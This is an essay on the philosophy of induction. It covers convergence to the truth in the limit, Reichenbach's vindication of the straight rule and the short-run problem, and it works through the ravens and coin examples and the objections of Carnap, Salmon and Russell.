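# Convergence in the limit and the short-run problem: from the vindication of induction to guarantees for AI agents

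## What does it mean for a method to converge to the truth in the limit?

Convergence in the limit is a standard for judging methods of inquiry. A method meets it if its answers eventually become right and stay right as observations accumulate without end. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed the idea in the late nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, used it to defend induction in the 1930s. Critics soon raised the short-run problem, which is that a method can meet the standard and still give absurd answers for longer than anyone will live. Much later work, above all in formal learning theory, keeps the standard and adds conditions on how methods behave in the short run. The debate now also matters in practice, because some theorems about AI systems hold only in the limit.

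### Hume's problem

Bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), asked what argument leads from the past cases to the next one. Demonstrative reasoning, the kind geometers use, cannot provide this argument, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Anyone can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. Reasoning from experience cannot provide it either, because it already assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the point in question. Hume accepted that people draw such inferences. The difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, is to understand their foundation.

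Some replies look for an argument that the evidence makes the general conclusion probable, or at least well confirmed. Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, contrasts these with a reply that gives up certainty about any particular conclusion and requires only a method that is bound to reach the truth eventually. Peirce's example was an ancient Greek who has watched the tide rise every half-day and provisionally accepts that it always will. Peirce thought this acceptance was justified because it comes from a method that, "persisted in, must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, emphasizes the word "must". Peirce meant a method that reaches the truth in every world compatible with what the inquirer does not doubt, not one that just happens to reach it in the actual world. The inquirer can therefore check the guarantee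 without first knowing which world is the actual one.

### Methods, data streams and the ravens

In a standard example, an ornithologist wants to know whether all ravens are black and examines ravens one at a time. The answer is either yes or no, and each raven is either black or nonblack.

A *data stream* is the endless sequence of observations that a possible world would supply if inquiry never stopped. No one has to observe the whole stream. It includes what the ornithologist would have seen by the tenth raven, or the ten-thousandth, had the work gone on that long.

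The *background assumptions* are what the inquirer takes for granted about which data streams are possible. In the raven problem, the only assumption is that either all ravens are black or a nonblack raven would turn up sooner or later. Exactly one possible stream contains only black ravens. Every other possible stream contains a nonblack raven, but there is no limit on how late the first one can appear.

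A *method* is a rule that gives an answer, an estimate or "no answer yet" for every finite body of evidence, including evidence that the ornithologist will never receive. Schulte stresses how little this definition demands. It leaves open whether giving an answer means believing it or only working with it for the time being, and it places no conditions on how the method reaches its answer. A method need not even be computable, although much of the field studies only computable methods.

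The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) compares two methods for answering whether all ravens are black. The bold method gives the answer "yes" after the first black raven and changes it permanently to "no" if a nonblack raven appears. The sceptical method gives only answers that the evidence entails, so it gives none while every observed raven is black and gives "no" once a nonblack raven appears.

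Suppose the third raven is white. The bold method answers yes, yes, no, no, and so on, and is right from the third observation onwards. If the first white raven is number 1,000, the method gives 999 wrong answers and is right from then on. If all ravens are black, it is right from the start. The sceptical method also ends up right if there is a nonblack raven, and it avoids the earlier wrong answers. But if all ravens are black, it gives "no answer yet" forever and never reaches the truth.

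This argument against the sceptical method is consistent with the sceptic's point that the next raven may be white, however many black ones we have seen. The objection is only that someone who follows the method in a world where all ravens are black will never have an answer to the question that started the inquiry. The argument therefore has force only for people who want an answer.

### Pointwise and uniform convergence

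The bold method has what mathematicians call *pointwise convergence*, which means that in every possible world there is some time after which the method is always right, though that time may differ from world to world. *Uniform convergence* is stronger because it requires a single time after which the method is always right in every possible world.

Let K be the set of worlds that the background assumptions allow, M the method, h(w) the right answer in world w, and w|m the first m observations in w. ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

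Pointwise: ∀w ∈ K ∃n ∀m ≥ n: M(w|m) = h(w)

Uniform: ∃n ∀w ∈ K ∀m ≥ n: M(w|m) = h(w)

The two lines differ only in the order of "for every world" and "there is a time." The order matters. Every person has a birthday, but that doesn't mean there is one day that is everybody's birthday. A uniform guarantee always implies a pointwise one, since a time that works for all worlds works for each, but the ravens example shows that the converse is false.

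Learning theorists call a method *reliable* if it converges pointwise to the right answer in every world the background assumptions allow. The bold method is therefore reliable and the sceptical method is not.

Uniform convergence would be better, because an ornithologist could then look up the number n, examine n ravens and stop. But no method can provide it in the raven problem. Suppose some method M were right in every world from the n-th observation onwards. The background assumption allows a world where all ravens are black, and also one where the first n ravens are black and the next is white. After n observations the evidence in both worlds is n black ravens, so M must give the same output in both. The right answer is yes in the first world and no in the second, so M is wrong in one of them. The same argument applies to every n, so no method converges uniformly here.

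The proof assumes only that M gives the same output for the same evidence. More computing power or a cleverer rule of inference would not help, so Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, calls the result mathematically inescapable. In the all-black world, a method that does converge pointwise must at some time begin to answer yes and never stop. For any later time, there is a world in which the first white raven appears just after it. In that world, the method still answers yes at that time, and is wrong. So for every such method and any time limit, there is a world in which the method takes longer than that to reach the truth.

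A stronger background assumption would change this. If the ornithologist knew that any nonblack raven would show up among the first hundred, the bold method would be right in every world from the hundredth observation on. But by then the observations and the assumption would together entail the answer, leaving no induction to justify. Schulte reports that, in general, a worst-case limit on how long a method takes to reach the truth is feasible only where the data will eventually entail the right answer.

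### When the answer is a number

Some questions call for an estimate. The ornithologist might ask what share of ravens is black, meaning the value, if there is one, that the share of black ravens among those observed approaches as the observations go on forever. This value is called the limiting relative frequency. Requiring the estimate to become exactly right and stay that way would be too strict. Suppose that black and white ravens alternate, starting with a black one, so that the limiting relative frequency is one half. If the estimate is the share observed so far, it is exactly right after every even number of ravens and too high after every odd number, however long the observations continue.

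What does happen is that the error shrinks. After an odd number m of ravens it is 1/(2m), which means that from the fiftieth raven onwards the observed share always lies within one percentage point of the truth. For a tighter margin the ornithologist must wait longer, but for any margin there is such a time. This is convergence for estimates: the error falls below any margin and stays there. With p(w) for the limiting relative frequency in world w and c for the margin, the pointwise version is

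∀w ∈ K ∀c > 0 ∃n ∀m ≥ n: |M(w|m) − p(w)| < c

and the uniform version again moves "there is a time" in front of "for every world", so that for each margin a single n serves everywhere.

The straight rule, which Reichenbach defended, estimates the limit as the share observed so far. As Schulte (2001) notes in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, it converges pointwise wherever a limit exists. This is little more than a restatement of the definition of a limit. No method converges uniformly here either, if the inquirer assumes only that a limit exists. Any n observations might be followed by an endless run of black ravens, making their limiting relative frequency 1, or by an endless run of white ones, making it 0. No estimate made at time n is within, say, a quarter of both 0 and 1.

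An estimate can converge to the limit of a relative frequency only if that limit exists, and it may not. Suppose ravens appear in blocks that double in length (one black, two white, four black, eight white, and so on). The share of black ravens seen so far then keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so it has no limit.

### "No bell tolls"

In the all-black world, the bold method has reached the truth after one raven, but the ornithologist who follows it cannot tell, because the evidence after one raven, or after a million, also fits a world in which the next one is white. Learning theorists like to make this point with a line from the American philosopher and psychologist William James. In *The Will to Believe*, a defence of religious faith, James wrote as an empiricist that "no bell in us tolls" to announce beyond doubt that a person has found the truth. He accepted that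 people can attain the truth but denied that they can know infallibly when they have done so.

For the ravens, one can prove that there is no bell, meaning a signal based on the evidence so far that sounds only when the method has settled on the truth. Such a bell would require less than uniform convergence does, because it could sound at different times in different worlds. Suppose it sounded in the all-black world after n ravens, when the method's answer was yes. In the world where the first n ravens are black and raven n + 1 is white, the evidence after n ravens is the same, so the bell would sound there too, even though the method's answer would be wrong. The bell can therefore never sound in the all-black world.

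Once a white raven appears, everyone can see that the question is closed. Only the general conclusion that all ravens are black, which is the one Hume asked about, always stays open to revision. Someone who relies on the bold method can be certain that it will settle on the right answer but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, may never be certain that the present answer is right.

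### What the guarantee takes for granted

The certainty about the method is conditional, because "every possible world" means every world in K. If the actual world lies outside K, the guarantee does not apply to it. Lin shows why this matters by dropping the assumption that a nonblack raven would turn up. In what Lin calls the hard raven problem, a white raven may stay hidden forever. Two worlds can then produce the same endless stream of black ravens, although all ravens are black in only one of them. Since the evidence is the same at every stage, any method gives the same sequence of answers in both worlds, and that sequence cannot settle on the correct answer in both. No method therefore converges to the truth in every world of the hard problem, even pointwise.

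One response is to ask a more modest question, about only the ravens that will ever be observed. Schulte remarks that even if some white raven is never observed, the generalization "all ravens are black" still gets the observations right, which is enough for an inquirer who cares only about observed ravens. Lin thinks this response is harder to defend than it looks, because it presupposes a strict view of what scientists should care about. Someone who wants to know about all ravens, seen or unseen, still lacks an answer. Lin instead proposes keeping the full question and settling for convergence in almost all worlds, in a precise sense of "almost all".

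Physicists face the same choice. Schulte applies the framework to the question of whether a certain particle exists, and the example works because it assumes that a real particle will not escape detection forever. No finite run of failed experiments could establish that assumption, but it is much weaker than the principle that Hume said every argument from experience presupposes, namely that the future will resemble the past. The assumption about the ravens does not imply Hume's principle, because for every n it allows a world in which the first n ravens are black and every later raven is white.

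## How did Reichenbach argue that induction succeeds if any method does?

Peirce defended the ancient Greek's conclusion about the tides on the grounds that the method behind it eventually corrects its errors. Reichenbach's 1938 argument makes this idea precise for frequencies. It also allows that there may be no stable frequency to find, in which case every method would fail.

### Peirce on self-correction

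Many of Peirce's contemporaries would have calculated the probability of the next high tide. Peirce retold the story of the tides to attack them in a 1903 lecture (the manuscript is transcribed on FromThePage). He complained that most treatises give the probability of another rise after N rises in a row as (N + 1)/(N + 2). Peirce took a probability to be the frequency of something in a long run of experience, so he asked which run of cases this fraction describes. The only candidate seemed to be all the occasions on which someone observes a new phenomenon N times in succession, and he thought that class too vague to yield statistics. He imagined two friends on a country walk who meet three acquaintances, all Baptists. By the formula, the next acquaintance they met would be a Baptist with probability four fifths.

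Peirce attached the guarantee to the method rather than to its conclusions. As Mayo explains in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2005), he thought that a conclusion about the world could have a frequency of being true only "if universes were as plentiful as blackberries". In the one universe there is, we can still ask how trustworthy a procedure is. The example in FromThePage's *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903) is a bag of beans of two kinds. Someone finds that about a tenth of a sample are of one kind and infers the same of the whole bag. Either this is right, or further sampling will correct it. In a manuscript, FromThePage's *A Neglected Argument* (1908), Peirce describes how estimates converge. An inquirer makes a new estimate with every new instance, and for any given size of error, some estimate will be the last to be that far wrong.

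Peirce valued eventual correction more in some cases than in others. The weakest kind of induction, which he called the "pooh-pooh argument", concludes that something does not exist because no evidence of it has turned up. The bold method reasons this way about nonblack ravens. Peirce's only defense of such reasoning was that it eventually leads to the truth if steadily pursued (FromThePage transcription of the lecture, under the heading of rudimentary induction). He called this a very weak justification and would have given up the argument if people could do without it.

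Most commentators have thought that self-correction fails to justify even the better kinds of induction. Mayo disagrees, but only by giving self-correction a stronger meaning, in which evidence supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis has passed a test that would very probably have exposed an error if there had been one. This standard applies to tests already carried out, and a guarantee about the long run does not meet it.

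The promise also assumes that there is a fixed proportion for continued sampling to approach. A bag of beans contains a definite share of each kind, but the frequencies in an endless sequence of observations may never settle, as the example of the ravens in blocks of doubling length showed.

### The argument of 1938

In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) began by agreeing with Hume that nobody can show that the conclusion of an inductive inference is true. But he rejected Hume's assumption that justifying the inference requires showing this. Such a proof would justify the inference, but something less might also be enough.

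Reichenbach gave the example of a physician who does not know whether an operation will save a gravely ill patient, but is sure that nothing else could. The operation is justified even though nobody knows that it will work. Reichenbach saw that the comparison is imperfect, because the physician uses induction from past experience to conclude that only an operation could help. A defence of induction has to show, without using induction, that induction will succeed if any method does.

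To argue that induction succeeds if any method does, Reichenbach needed to give induction a definite aim. He proposed that the aim is to find series of events in which the frequency of some outcome approaches a limit, because he found the usual answer, foreseeing the future, too vague. He defined probabilities as such limits and regarded strict causal laws as the special case in which the limit is 1. He called a world "predictable" if it is orderly enough to contain series with limits, and admitted that we do not know whether ours is.

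If the series has a limit, the straight rule's estimates converge to it, by the definition of a limit. If the series has no limit, no method can find one. So if any method finds the limit in some world, the straight rule finds it there too.

Wesley Salmon, a former student of Reichenbach's, set out the argument as a table of methods against kinds of world. Schurz (2021) reproduces the table in *Reichenbach's best alternative account to the problem of induction*. The version below adds a few more methods.

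| Method | The frequency has a limit | The frequency has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | Comes within any margin of the limit and stays there | Fails |
| Observed share plus a fixed amount | Ends up wrong by that amount | Fails |
| A clairvoyant's forecast of the limit | May succeed or fail | Fails |
| Make no estimate | Fails | Fails |

The second row gives a contrast that Reichenbach himself drew. If the observed share approaches 0.5 and someone always adds 0.1 to it, the estimates approach 0.6, and more evidence will not correct them. No rule in the table beats the straight rule in either column, though Reichenbach admitted that some rules not in the table match it in both.

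Shaffer (2019), in *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction*, states the argument in a common textbook form, which starts from the premise that nature either is or is not uniform. Salmon objected that this is a false dichotomy, since nature could be uniform to any degree. That is a fair criticism of the textbook wording, but it does not affect the table, because a given series either has a limit or lacks one.

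### Wagers and clairvoyants

The argument defends the continued use of the straight rule, but someone who has seen 70 black ravens out of 100 also wants to know how to treat that single estimate of 70%. Reichenbach called the estimate a "posit", something we treat as true for the purpose of acting, as a gambler does in placing a bet. A gambler who bets that a die will not show a one makes what Reichenbach called an appraised posit, because the gambler knows that the chance of winning is 5/6. The estimate of 70% is a blind posit, because we do not know how good it is, only that we have none better.

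Further knowledge can turn a blind posit into an appraised one. Reichenbach imagined three urns in which the share of white balls is a quarter, a half and three quarters. Someone picks an urn without knowing which it is, draws a ball four times, putting it back each time, and gets white three times. By the straight rule, the share in this urn is three quarters. If each urn was equally likely to be picked, the chance that this is right is 27/46, or about 59%. But the calculation relies on what we already believe about the urns, and those beliefs rest on other posits, some of which are always blind. In the closing pages of the book, which an anthology reprints as part of Reichenbach's *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, he concluded that the whole system of knowledge is a blind posit.

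Reichenbach considered the objection that a clairvoyant might name the limit after three observations, and so be a better bet than the straight rule. He granted that a real clairvoyant would be very welcome, but replied that if the forecast is correct, the observed share must eventually agree with it, so the straight rule will lead to the same answer. He added that the clairvoyant may be a fraud. To find out, we would compare the forecasts with what happens and infer from a good record that later forecasts will also be good, which is an induction. We have no advance guarantee that the clairvoyant will find the limit, as we do for the straight rule if there is a limit to find.

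A critic might object that a clairvoyant could correctly predict every event in a world where no ordinary series has a limit. Reichenbach replied that such a world would still contain a series with a limit, because the clairvoyant's record of hits and misses would have a limit of 1. The right-hand column of the table therefore represents total failure only if it covers everyone's record of predictions as well as the events themselves.

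Reichenbach compared us to a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea. Nobody can tell him whether there are any fish, but he should still cast his net, since otherwise he is certain to catch nothing.

### Feigl on vindication

Herbert Feigl, an Austrian philosopher associated with the Vienna Circle, had reached much the same view independently. In *The Logical Character of the Principle of Induction*, Feigl (1934) argued that the principle is a rule of procedure rather than a proposition, like the rule in logic that lets us assert a conclusion once we have its premises. If it described the world, it would itself be a generalization that needed inductive support, and if no observation could count against it, it would give no information about the world. Because a rule is neither true nor false, nobody can be asked to prove it true.

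One can still ask for a reason to follow the straight rule, and Feigl later distinguished two kinds of reason. To validate an inference or a rule is to derive it from a more basic rule. For example, the straight rule validates the estimate that 70% of ravens are black when 70 of 100 observed ravens were black. To vindicate a rule is to show that adopting it serves some aim. The most basic rules can't be validated, and Hume's problem concerns a rule of that sort. In *On the Vindication of Induction*, Feigl (1961) argued that it still makes sense to ask for a vindication. He was replying to the many philosophers who thought Hume's problem was confused. They held that being reasonable just means reasoning inductively, so asking whether induction is reasonable amounts to asking whether it is reasonable to be reasonable. Feigl answered that "reasonable" is ambiguous in this argument.

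Feigl acknowledged that this vindication is unusual. A prospector who digs for gold needs some evidence that there is gold in the area, and without it we would call the digging wishful thinking. Reichenbach's fisherman has no such evidence of fish. Feigl replied that nobody can supply evidence of success for induction in general, which makes this a "limiting or degenerate case of justification". I think the prospector and the fisherman differ in the alternatives they have.

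 The prospector can dig somewhere more promising, while someone who wants to predict has nowhere better to go.

A vindication of this kind gives no reason to believe any particular prediction. Laurence BonJour, whom Shaffer quotes, objected that it is therefore compatible with the deepest scepticism and hardly counts as a solution to Hume's problem. Reichenbach accepted the premise, writing that as a philosopher he knew that belief in the success of induction is not justifiable. But he saw no need to talk people out of this belief, because it leads them to act as they would if they accepted the wager. The vindication answers Hume if the question is whether someone who has to act has a reason to use the rule, but not if it is whether there is reason to think bread will nourish tomorrow.

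### Did Reichenbach change the aim?

The argument succeeds easily because the rule is so close to the aim. A rule that repeats the observed share is almost bound to find the limit of the observed shares. Schurz objects that Reichenbach claimed to make the aim of foreseeing the future precise but in fact replaced it with a different aim. For example, one should look at today's weather to forecast whether it will rain in London tomorrow, but not necessarily to estimate how often it rains there in the long run.

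Schurz finds that Reichenbach moved between different versions of the argument without marking the changes. The claim that induction does at least as well as any other method is false if the aim is to predict events. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the straight rule's estimates will converge to the limit of one half, but someone who uses the rule to predict each toss will be wrong about half the time, while a perfect clairvoyant would never be wrong. The claim is true if the aim is to find the limit, but it then follows almost immediately from the definition of a limit.

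Reichenbach had anticipated part of this. He accepted that his proof was a tautology, and it had to be one, because any premise with content about the world would have needed inductive support. On the aim, he wrote that "he who wants to predict must say what he understands by predicting". He then argued that his definition excludes nothing of value, since any successful method of prediction has a record of success that is itself a series with a limit. A series without a limit is also acceptable if it can be divided into series that have one. For example, the ravens in blocks of doubling length can be divided into the odd-numbered blocks, which are all black, and the even-numbered blocks, which are all white.

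This reply shows that a world in which prediction succeeds will contain limits to find, but someone who finds them may still predict less well than others can, as in the coin example. In his *Theory of Probability* of 1949, which Schurz quotes, Reichenbach conceded that induction may not be the best method of approximation, but added that it can help us find better ones. He said we should count a soothsayer's successes and keep consulting anyone whose record is good. In this third version of the argument, induction selects among methods. The philosopher Brian Skyrms objected that it gives us grounds for trusting a successful soothsayer without showing that our own predictions will be equally successful. Reichenbach did not prove that they will be, and Schurz tries to do so in his work on meta-induction, which applies induction to the track records of methods.

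So Reichenbach proved a result about limits, but he did not prove what most people worried about short-run predictions, such as one about the next loaf of bread, would want. Salmon, who spent decades on the problem, acknowledged in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* (1991) that the argument had persuaded few philosophers. He maintained that the programme can succeed with some additional considerations, including a crucial one that Reichenbach himself had supplied.

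### Russell's artificial classes

In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Bertrand Russell argued that Reichenbach's principle is false. Suppose that every raven observed so far is black. Then every raven observed so far also belongs to the class of black things other than the next raven. Induction therefore tells us to expect the next raven to belong to this class, but the class excludes it by definition. We can construct endlessly many such classes. Russell concluded that induction works only for classes whose members share suitable properties, and that we must know, independently of experience, something about which properties those are.

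Reichenbach replied in a long letter of 1949, which Pincock discusses in *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism*. He argued that a posit is a decision, so it cannot be false, and that the straight rule approaches the correct limit even for Russell's classes if one keeps observing. For example, a class might contain the first 100 ravens and none of the later ones. After 100 ravens the observed share is 1, and the rule gives a badly wrong estimate. The share falls to a half after 200 ravens and a tenth after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards the correct limit of 0. Reichenbach also rejected Russell's demand for degrees of rational belief, calling the idea of rational belief "the root of all evil in the theory of knowledge".

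The reply is correct about the theorem, because the proof doesn't depend on how natural a class is. Pincock thinks it misses the force of the objection, and illustrates this with one of Reichenbach's own examples. Chemists had melted almost every substance they had heated, but not carbon. The straight rule suggests that carbon never melts if we apply it to carbon alone, but that carbon will melt at a high enough temperature if we apply it to the other substances. Reichenbach thought chemists were right to let the second induction correct the first.

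Pincock then introduces the word "smelts", which applies to any substance that melts below 2,000 °C or never melts. Copper and iron melt below 2,000 °C, so they also smelt. Two chemists apply the same rule to these observations. One infers that every substance melts, and the other infers that every substance smelts. Carbon has not melted below 2,000 °C, so the first chemist expects it to melt at some higher temperature, while the second expects it never to melt.

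Pincock adds, following Russell, that both chemists can see that most uses of the rule will go wrong, which makes it incoherent for them to act on its predictions. This slightly overstates the case. Each class that contains the observed ravens but not the next one can be paired with a class that differs only in including it, so across all classes the rule is right about the next case as often as it is wrong. That is still no better than tossing a coin. To do better, the chemists need a reason to prefer "melts" to "smelts", and the vindication does not give them one, because it applies equally to the frequencies of both.

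## Why does convergence in the limit permit any behaviour in the short run?

Pincock's two chemists disagree because they apply the same rule to different classes. People who agree about the classes can disagree too, because infinitely many rules share the straight rule's guarantee. Reichenbach pointed this out himself in 1938. Write hₙ for the share observed after n cases. Instead of hₙ, someone might estimate the limit as

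hₙ + cₙ

where the correction cₙ can depend on n or on the observed share, as long as it shrinks to zero as n grows. The error of this estimate is at most the error of the observed share plus the size of the correction. If the series has a limit, both of these eventually fall below any margin and stay there, so the corrected estimates converge to the same limit. The straight rule is the special case in which the correction is always zero.

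Reichenbach therefore had to qualify the claim that the straight rule is necessary for finding limits. He wrote that anyone who wants to find the limit needs some rule from this set, but that any of them will do. He thought the choice among them mattered little because they all lead to the same value in the end, but it can matter a great deal to someone who has to act after a hundred cases.

Some corrections to the straight rule are modest. The rule of succession, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives the estimate (m + 1)/(n + 2) after m successes in n cases. This is the formula that Peirce attacked with the story of the Baptists. For 60 heads in 100 tosses it gives 61/102, or about 0.598, where the straight rule gives 0.60. The gap is wider with less evidence. If the first three ravens are black, the straight rule gives 1 and Laplace's rule gives 0.8.

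Laplace's rule is the straight rule with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail added to the record. If someone adds 300 imaginary heads instead, the estimate after 60 heads in 100 real tosses is 360/400, or 0.90. If heads keep coming up in 60% of tosses, the estimate falls to about 0.69 after 1,000 tosses and 0.61 after 10,000, and this rule also converges to 0.60.

### Any finite beginning will do

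The correction need not shrink gradually. Take any method M that converges, any time N, and any table T that lists an output for every possible body of evidence of up to N observations. The outputs in the table can be as foolish as we like. Now define a method M* that follows the table up to time N and M afterwards:

M*(w|m) = T(w|m) if m ≤ N

M*(w|m) = M(w|m) if m > N

Suppose M* replaces M's first N outputs with any others and then gives the same outputs as M. M* converges in every world in which M does. In any such world, there is a time n from which M is always right, so M* is always right from n or N + 1, whichever is later. For estimates, the same argument works for each margin of error, with "right" meaning within that margin. Pointwise convergence requires only that each world has some such time, so replacing the beginning of a method never affects whether it converges.

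Suppose that two people watch a coin land heads 60 times in 100 tosses. One uses the straight rule and estimates 0.60, the observed share of heads. The other adds 0.30 to that share until the millionth toss and nothing afterwards, so estimates 0.90. The second person treats this estimate as a fair price and, before each toss, pays about 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands heads. If heads keep coming up in 60% of tosses, the second person loses about 30 cents per ticket on average, or about $300,000 by the millionth toss. From then on the two estimates are identical, so both methods converge to 0.60, but the second person does not recover the loss.

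At one toss per second, the rule that adds 0.30 until the millionth toss would correct itself in less than twelve days. Another rule adds 0.30 until the three-billionth toss, which is about 95 years away, and the same construction works for every later N. So at any time, and for any number between 0 and 1, some convergent rule gives that number as its estimate. Although each convergent rule eventually settles down, there is no time by which all of them have done so.

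The same holds for yes-or-no questions. An ornithologist who has seen only black ravens could deny that all ravens are black until the millionth raven, then switch to the bold method, and the overall method would still be reliable. Similarly, a theorem shows that logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, remain logical inductors if someone changes their outputs at finitely many stages.

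Uniform convergence is more demanding than convergence in the limit alone because it sets a deadline. If the deadline is the hundredth observation, a method's outputs must be correct from then on, but its earlier outputs can be anything.

### What convergence does exclude

The philosopher Max Black argued that a "counter-inductive" method corrects itself just as much as the straight rule does. In this method, the less often something has happened, the higher the estimate of its limiting frequency. For example, one could use a coin's observed share of tails as the estimate for heads, and this estimate would also change with each new toss.

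Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, replied that revising an estimate does not necessarily improve it. If the share of heads approaches 0.60, the counter-inductive estimates approach 0.40, so further tosses bring them closer to the wrong value. Someone who persists with a counter-inductive method will be consistently inaccurate unless the limit is one half, a fault the straight rule does not have.

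This is a real difference between the two methods, but it depends on the word "persists". Someone who reasons counter-inductively for a million tosses and then adopts the straight rule is using a convergent method. Convergence excludes reasoning counter-inductively forever. So no finite record of someone's estimates, however strange, can show that their method fails to converge. A good record does not show that it converges either, since the person might follow the straight rule for a million tosses and add 0.30 to every estimate after that.

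### Carnap's and Salmon's objection

In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the logician Rudolf Carnap credited Reichenbach with seeing that a justification of induction must refer to some kind of success, not merely to agreement with how people already reason. He also agreed that any rule without the convergence property is inferior to Reichenbach's straight rule. But infinitely many rules have that property, including a suitably restricted version of Laplace's rule and the corresponding rule in Carnap's own system of inductive logic. Carnap concluded that his rule was justified to the same extent as Reichenbach's.

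Carnap gave examples of respectable rules whose estimates differ and asked which of them has more chance of success. Lin credits him with the stronger worry that convergence places no constraint at all on the short run, but Carnap's text does not claim this. The claim that any estimate is permissible now comes from the construction with the table.

Carnap thought the answer would require adding up the gains and losses from a comprehensive system of wagers made according to each rule, but he admitted that nobody had yet formulated this test exactly. One obstacle is that we don't know how the later coin tosses will turn out. The person who pays 90 cents a ticket loses money if heads keep coming up in 60% of tosses, but makes money if heads come up in 95% of them. Without knowing the later tosses, we would need some way to compare the rules across all possible outcomes to say which has the better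 balance.

Salmon's criterion for justification has the same problem. In his 1957 defence of Reichenbach's approach, he counted a rule as justified if it succeeds wherever any rival succeeds. If success means finding the limit, the straight rule meets this condition, but so does the rule that adds 0.30 for the first million tosses, because both succeed in exactly the worlds where a limit exists.

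Briesen's *In Defence of Science* cites Salmon's work of the 1960s for a simple version of the objection, that adding any function that converges to zero to the straight rule gives another rule with the same limit. Salmon accepted that Reichenbach's argument supports an infinite class of rules equally, but he looked for further conditions that would eliminate the straight rule's rivals, for example in *On Vindicating Induction*.

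Briesen regards the objection as serious but thinks that using the straight rule is still justified, because it is certain to find the limit if there is one. The straight rule does have this guarantee, but so does the method used by the person who estimates 0.90.

### Lateness, recognition and arbitrariness

One objection to the guarantee is that it favours no particular answer now. This is easy to confuse with two other objections, that convergence may come too late to be useful and that nobody can tell when it has come.

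Reichenbach accepted that the observed share may begin to settle only after everyone watching has died. For human purposes, he said, such a series is no different from one without a limit, and his argument already allowed for series without limits. We would have reason to give up prediction only if we knew that we were in such a world, and we do not know this. He proposed that the aim should be to find what he called a practical limit. In a later paper, *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, he explained that a series has a practical limit if it converges within a number of cases that is large but still accessible to human experience, even if it diverges later.

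The change of aim also reduces the number of acceptable rules. If people can observe at most 10,000 tosses, a rule that adds 0.30 until the millionth toss will miss the practical limit. Salmon (1957) reported in a footnote to *The Predictive Inference* that Hilary Putnam had studied a finite version of the probability concept in his doctoral dissertation and shown that it removes a good deal of the arbitrariness. Some arbitrariness remains, because a rule can add 0.30 until toss 5,000 and still find the practical limit well before toss 10,000. The estimate after 100 tosses can therefore still be 0.90. Reichenbach also did not specify how many cases count as accessible, and without a number we cannot say which rules the new aim excludes.

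A familiar complaint is that inquirers who use the straight rule cannot tell when their estimates have converged. Briesen agrees, but he thinks this reflects the open-endedness of science and does not make the rule irrational. This seems fair, because an inquirer who assumes only that a limit exists could not recognize convergence with any other method either.

Even if the straight rule were the only convergent rule, its estimates might approach the limit late, and nothing would signal that they had. Reichenbach's defenders can answer that no other method avoids these problems. That does not answer the complaint about arbitrariness, which is that too many methods do equally well. Conversely, an argument that singled out the straight rule would give us a reason to estimate 0.60 after 60 heads in 100 tosses, but we still would not know whether 0.60 is close to the limit.

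### Is the straight rule the least risky, or the simplest?

Reichenbach defended the straight rule by arguing that we do not know whether an arbitrarily chosen correction will speed up convergence or delay it. He therefore called a correction of zero "the value of the smallest risk", since any other "may worsen the convergence".

But other corrections may also improve it. If 60 of the first 100 tosses are heads and the coin then lands heads in nine of every ten tosses, the limit is 0.90. The rule that adds 300 imaginary heads gives 0.90 at toss 100 and stays close to it, whereas the straight rule comes within one percentage point only at around toss 3,000. If heads instead keep coming up in 60% of tosses, the straight rule is right at toss 100 and the other rule needs about 11,700 tosses to come within one percentage point. Each rule therefore risks being slower than the other. The straight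 rule carries no risk only if we measure risk by how far a rule may fall behind the straight rule, and that measure assumes what Reichenbach wanted to show.

We might instead measure the risk of an estimate by the largest error it could have. If we assume only that the frequency of heads has a limit, then after 60 heads in 100 tosses that limit could still be anything from 0 to 1. An estimate of 0.90 could therefore be wrong by as much as 0.90, and an estimate of 0.60 by as much as 0.60. The largest possible error is smallest for an estimate of 0.50, whatever the tosses have shown, so minimising risk on this measure means ignoring the evidence.

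Background knowledge can make one estimate less risky than another, but it does not always favour the straight rule. In a second version of Reichenbach's urn example, there are twenty urns. A quarter of the balls are white in nineteen of them, and three quarters are white in the other. After three white balls in four draws, the straight rule again gives three quarters, but the chance that this is the right share is now only 9/28, or about 32%. Reichenbach says we should estimate a quarter instead. Without background knowledge, we have no basis for calling a correction of zero safer than any other.

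His other reply, according to Briesen, was that the straight rule is simpler. Briesen adds that the rival rules work only because they approach the straight rule, which makes it seem more fundamental. But if the difference between two series of estimates shrinks to zero, each approaches the other, so one could equally say that the straight rule works because it approaches Laplace's rule.

Simplicity is a good reason for choosing between two ways of saying the same thing, such as giving a length in metres or in feet. It might also be enough to choose between convergent rules in the limit, where they all agree. But after 60 heads in 100 tosses, 0.60 and 0.90 are incompatible estimates that lead to different bets. Someone who prefers 0.60 because it comes from the simpler rule needs a reason to think that simpler rules are more accurate, or at least that they serve the inquirer's aims better,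 and the guarantee of convergence does not provide one.

### Peirce's cards

Philosophers also use "the problem of the short run" for a different difficulty, which Salmon (1955) took from Peirce in *The Short Run*. In Peirce's example, a man must draw one card from either of two packs, and he will never draw again. One pack has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has 25 black cards and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one everlasting misery. Peirce thought it would be "folly to deny" that he should choose the pack with more red cards. Yet Peirce also held that probability concerns inferences that people repeat indefinitely, and that it has no meaning for a single case considered in itself. It is then hard to say why the proportions should matter to this man.

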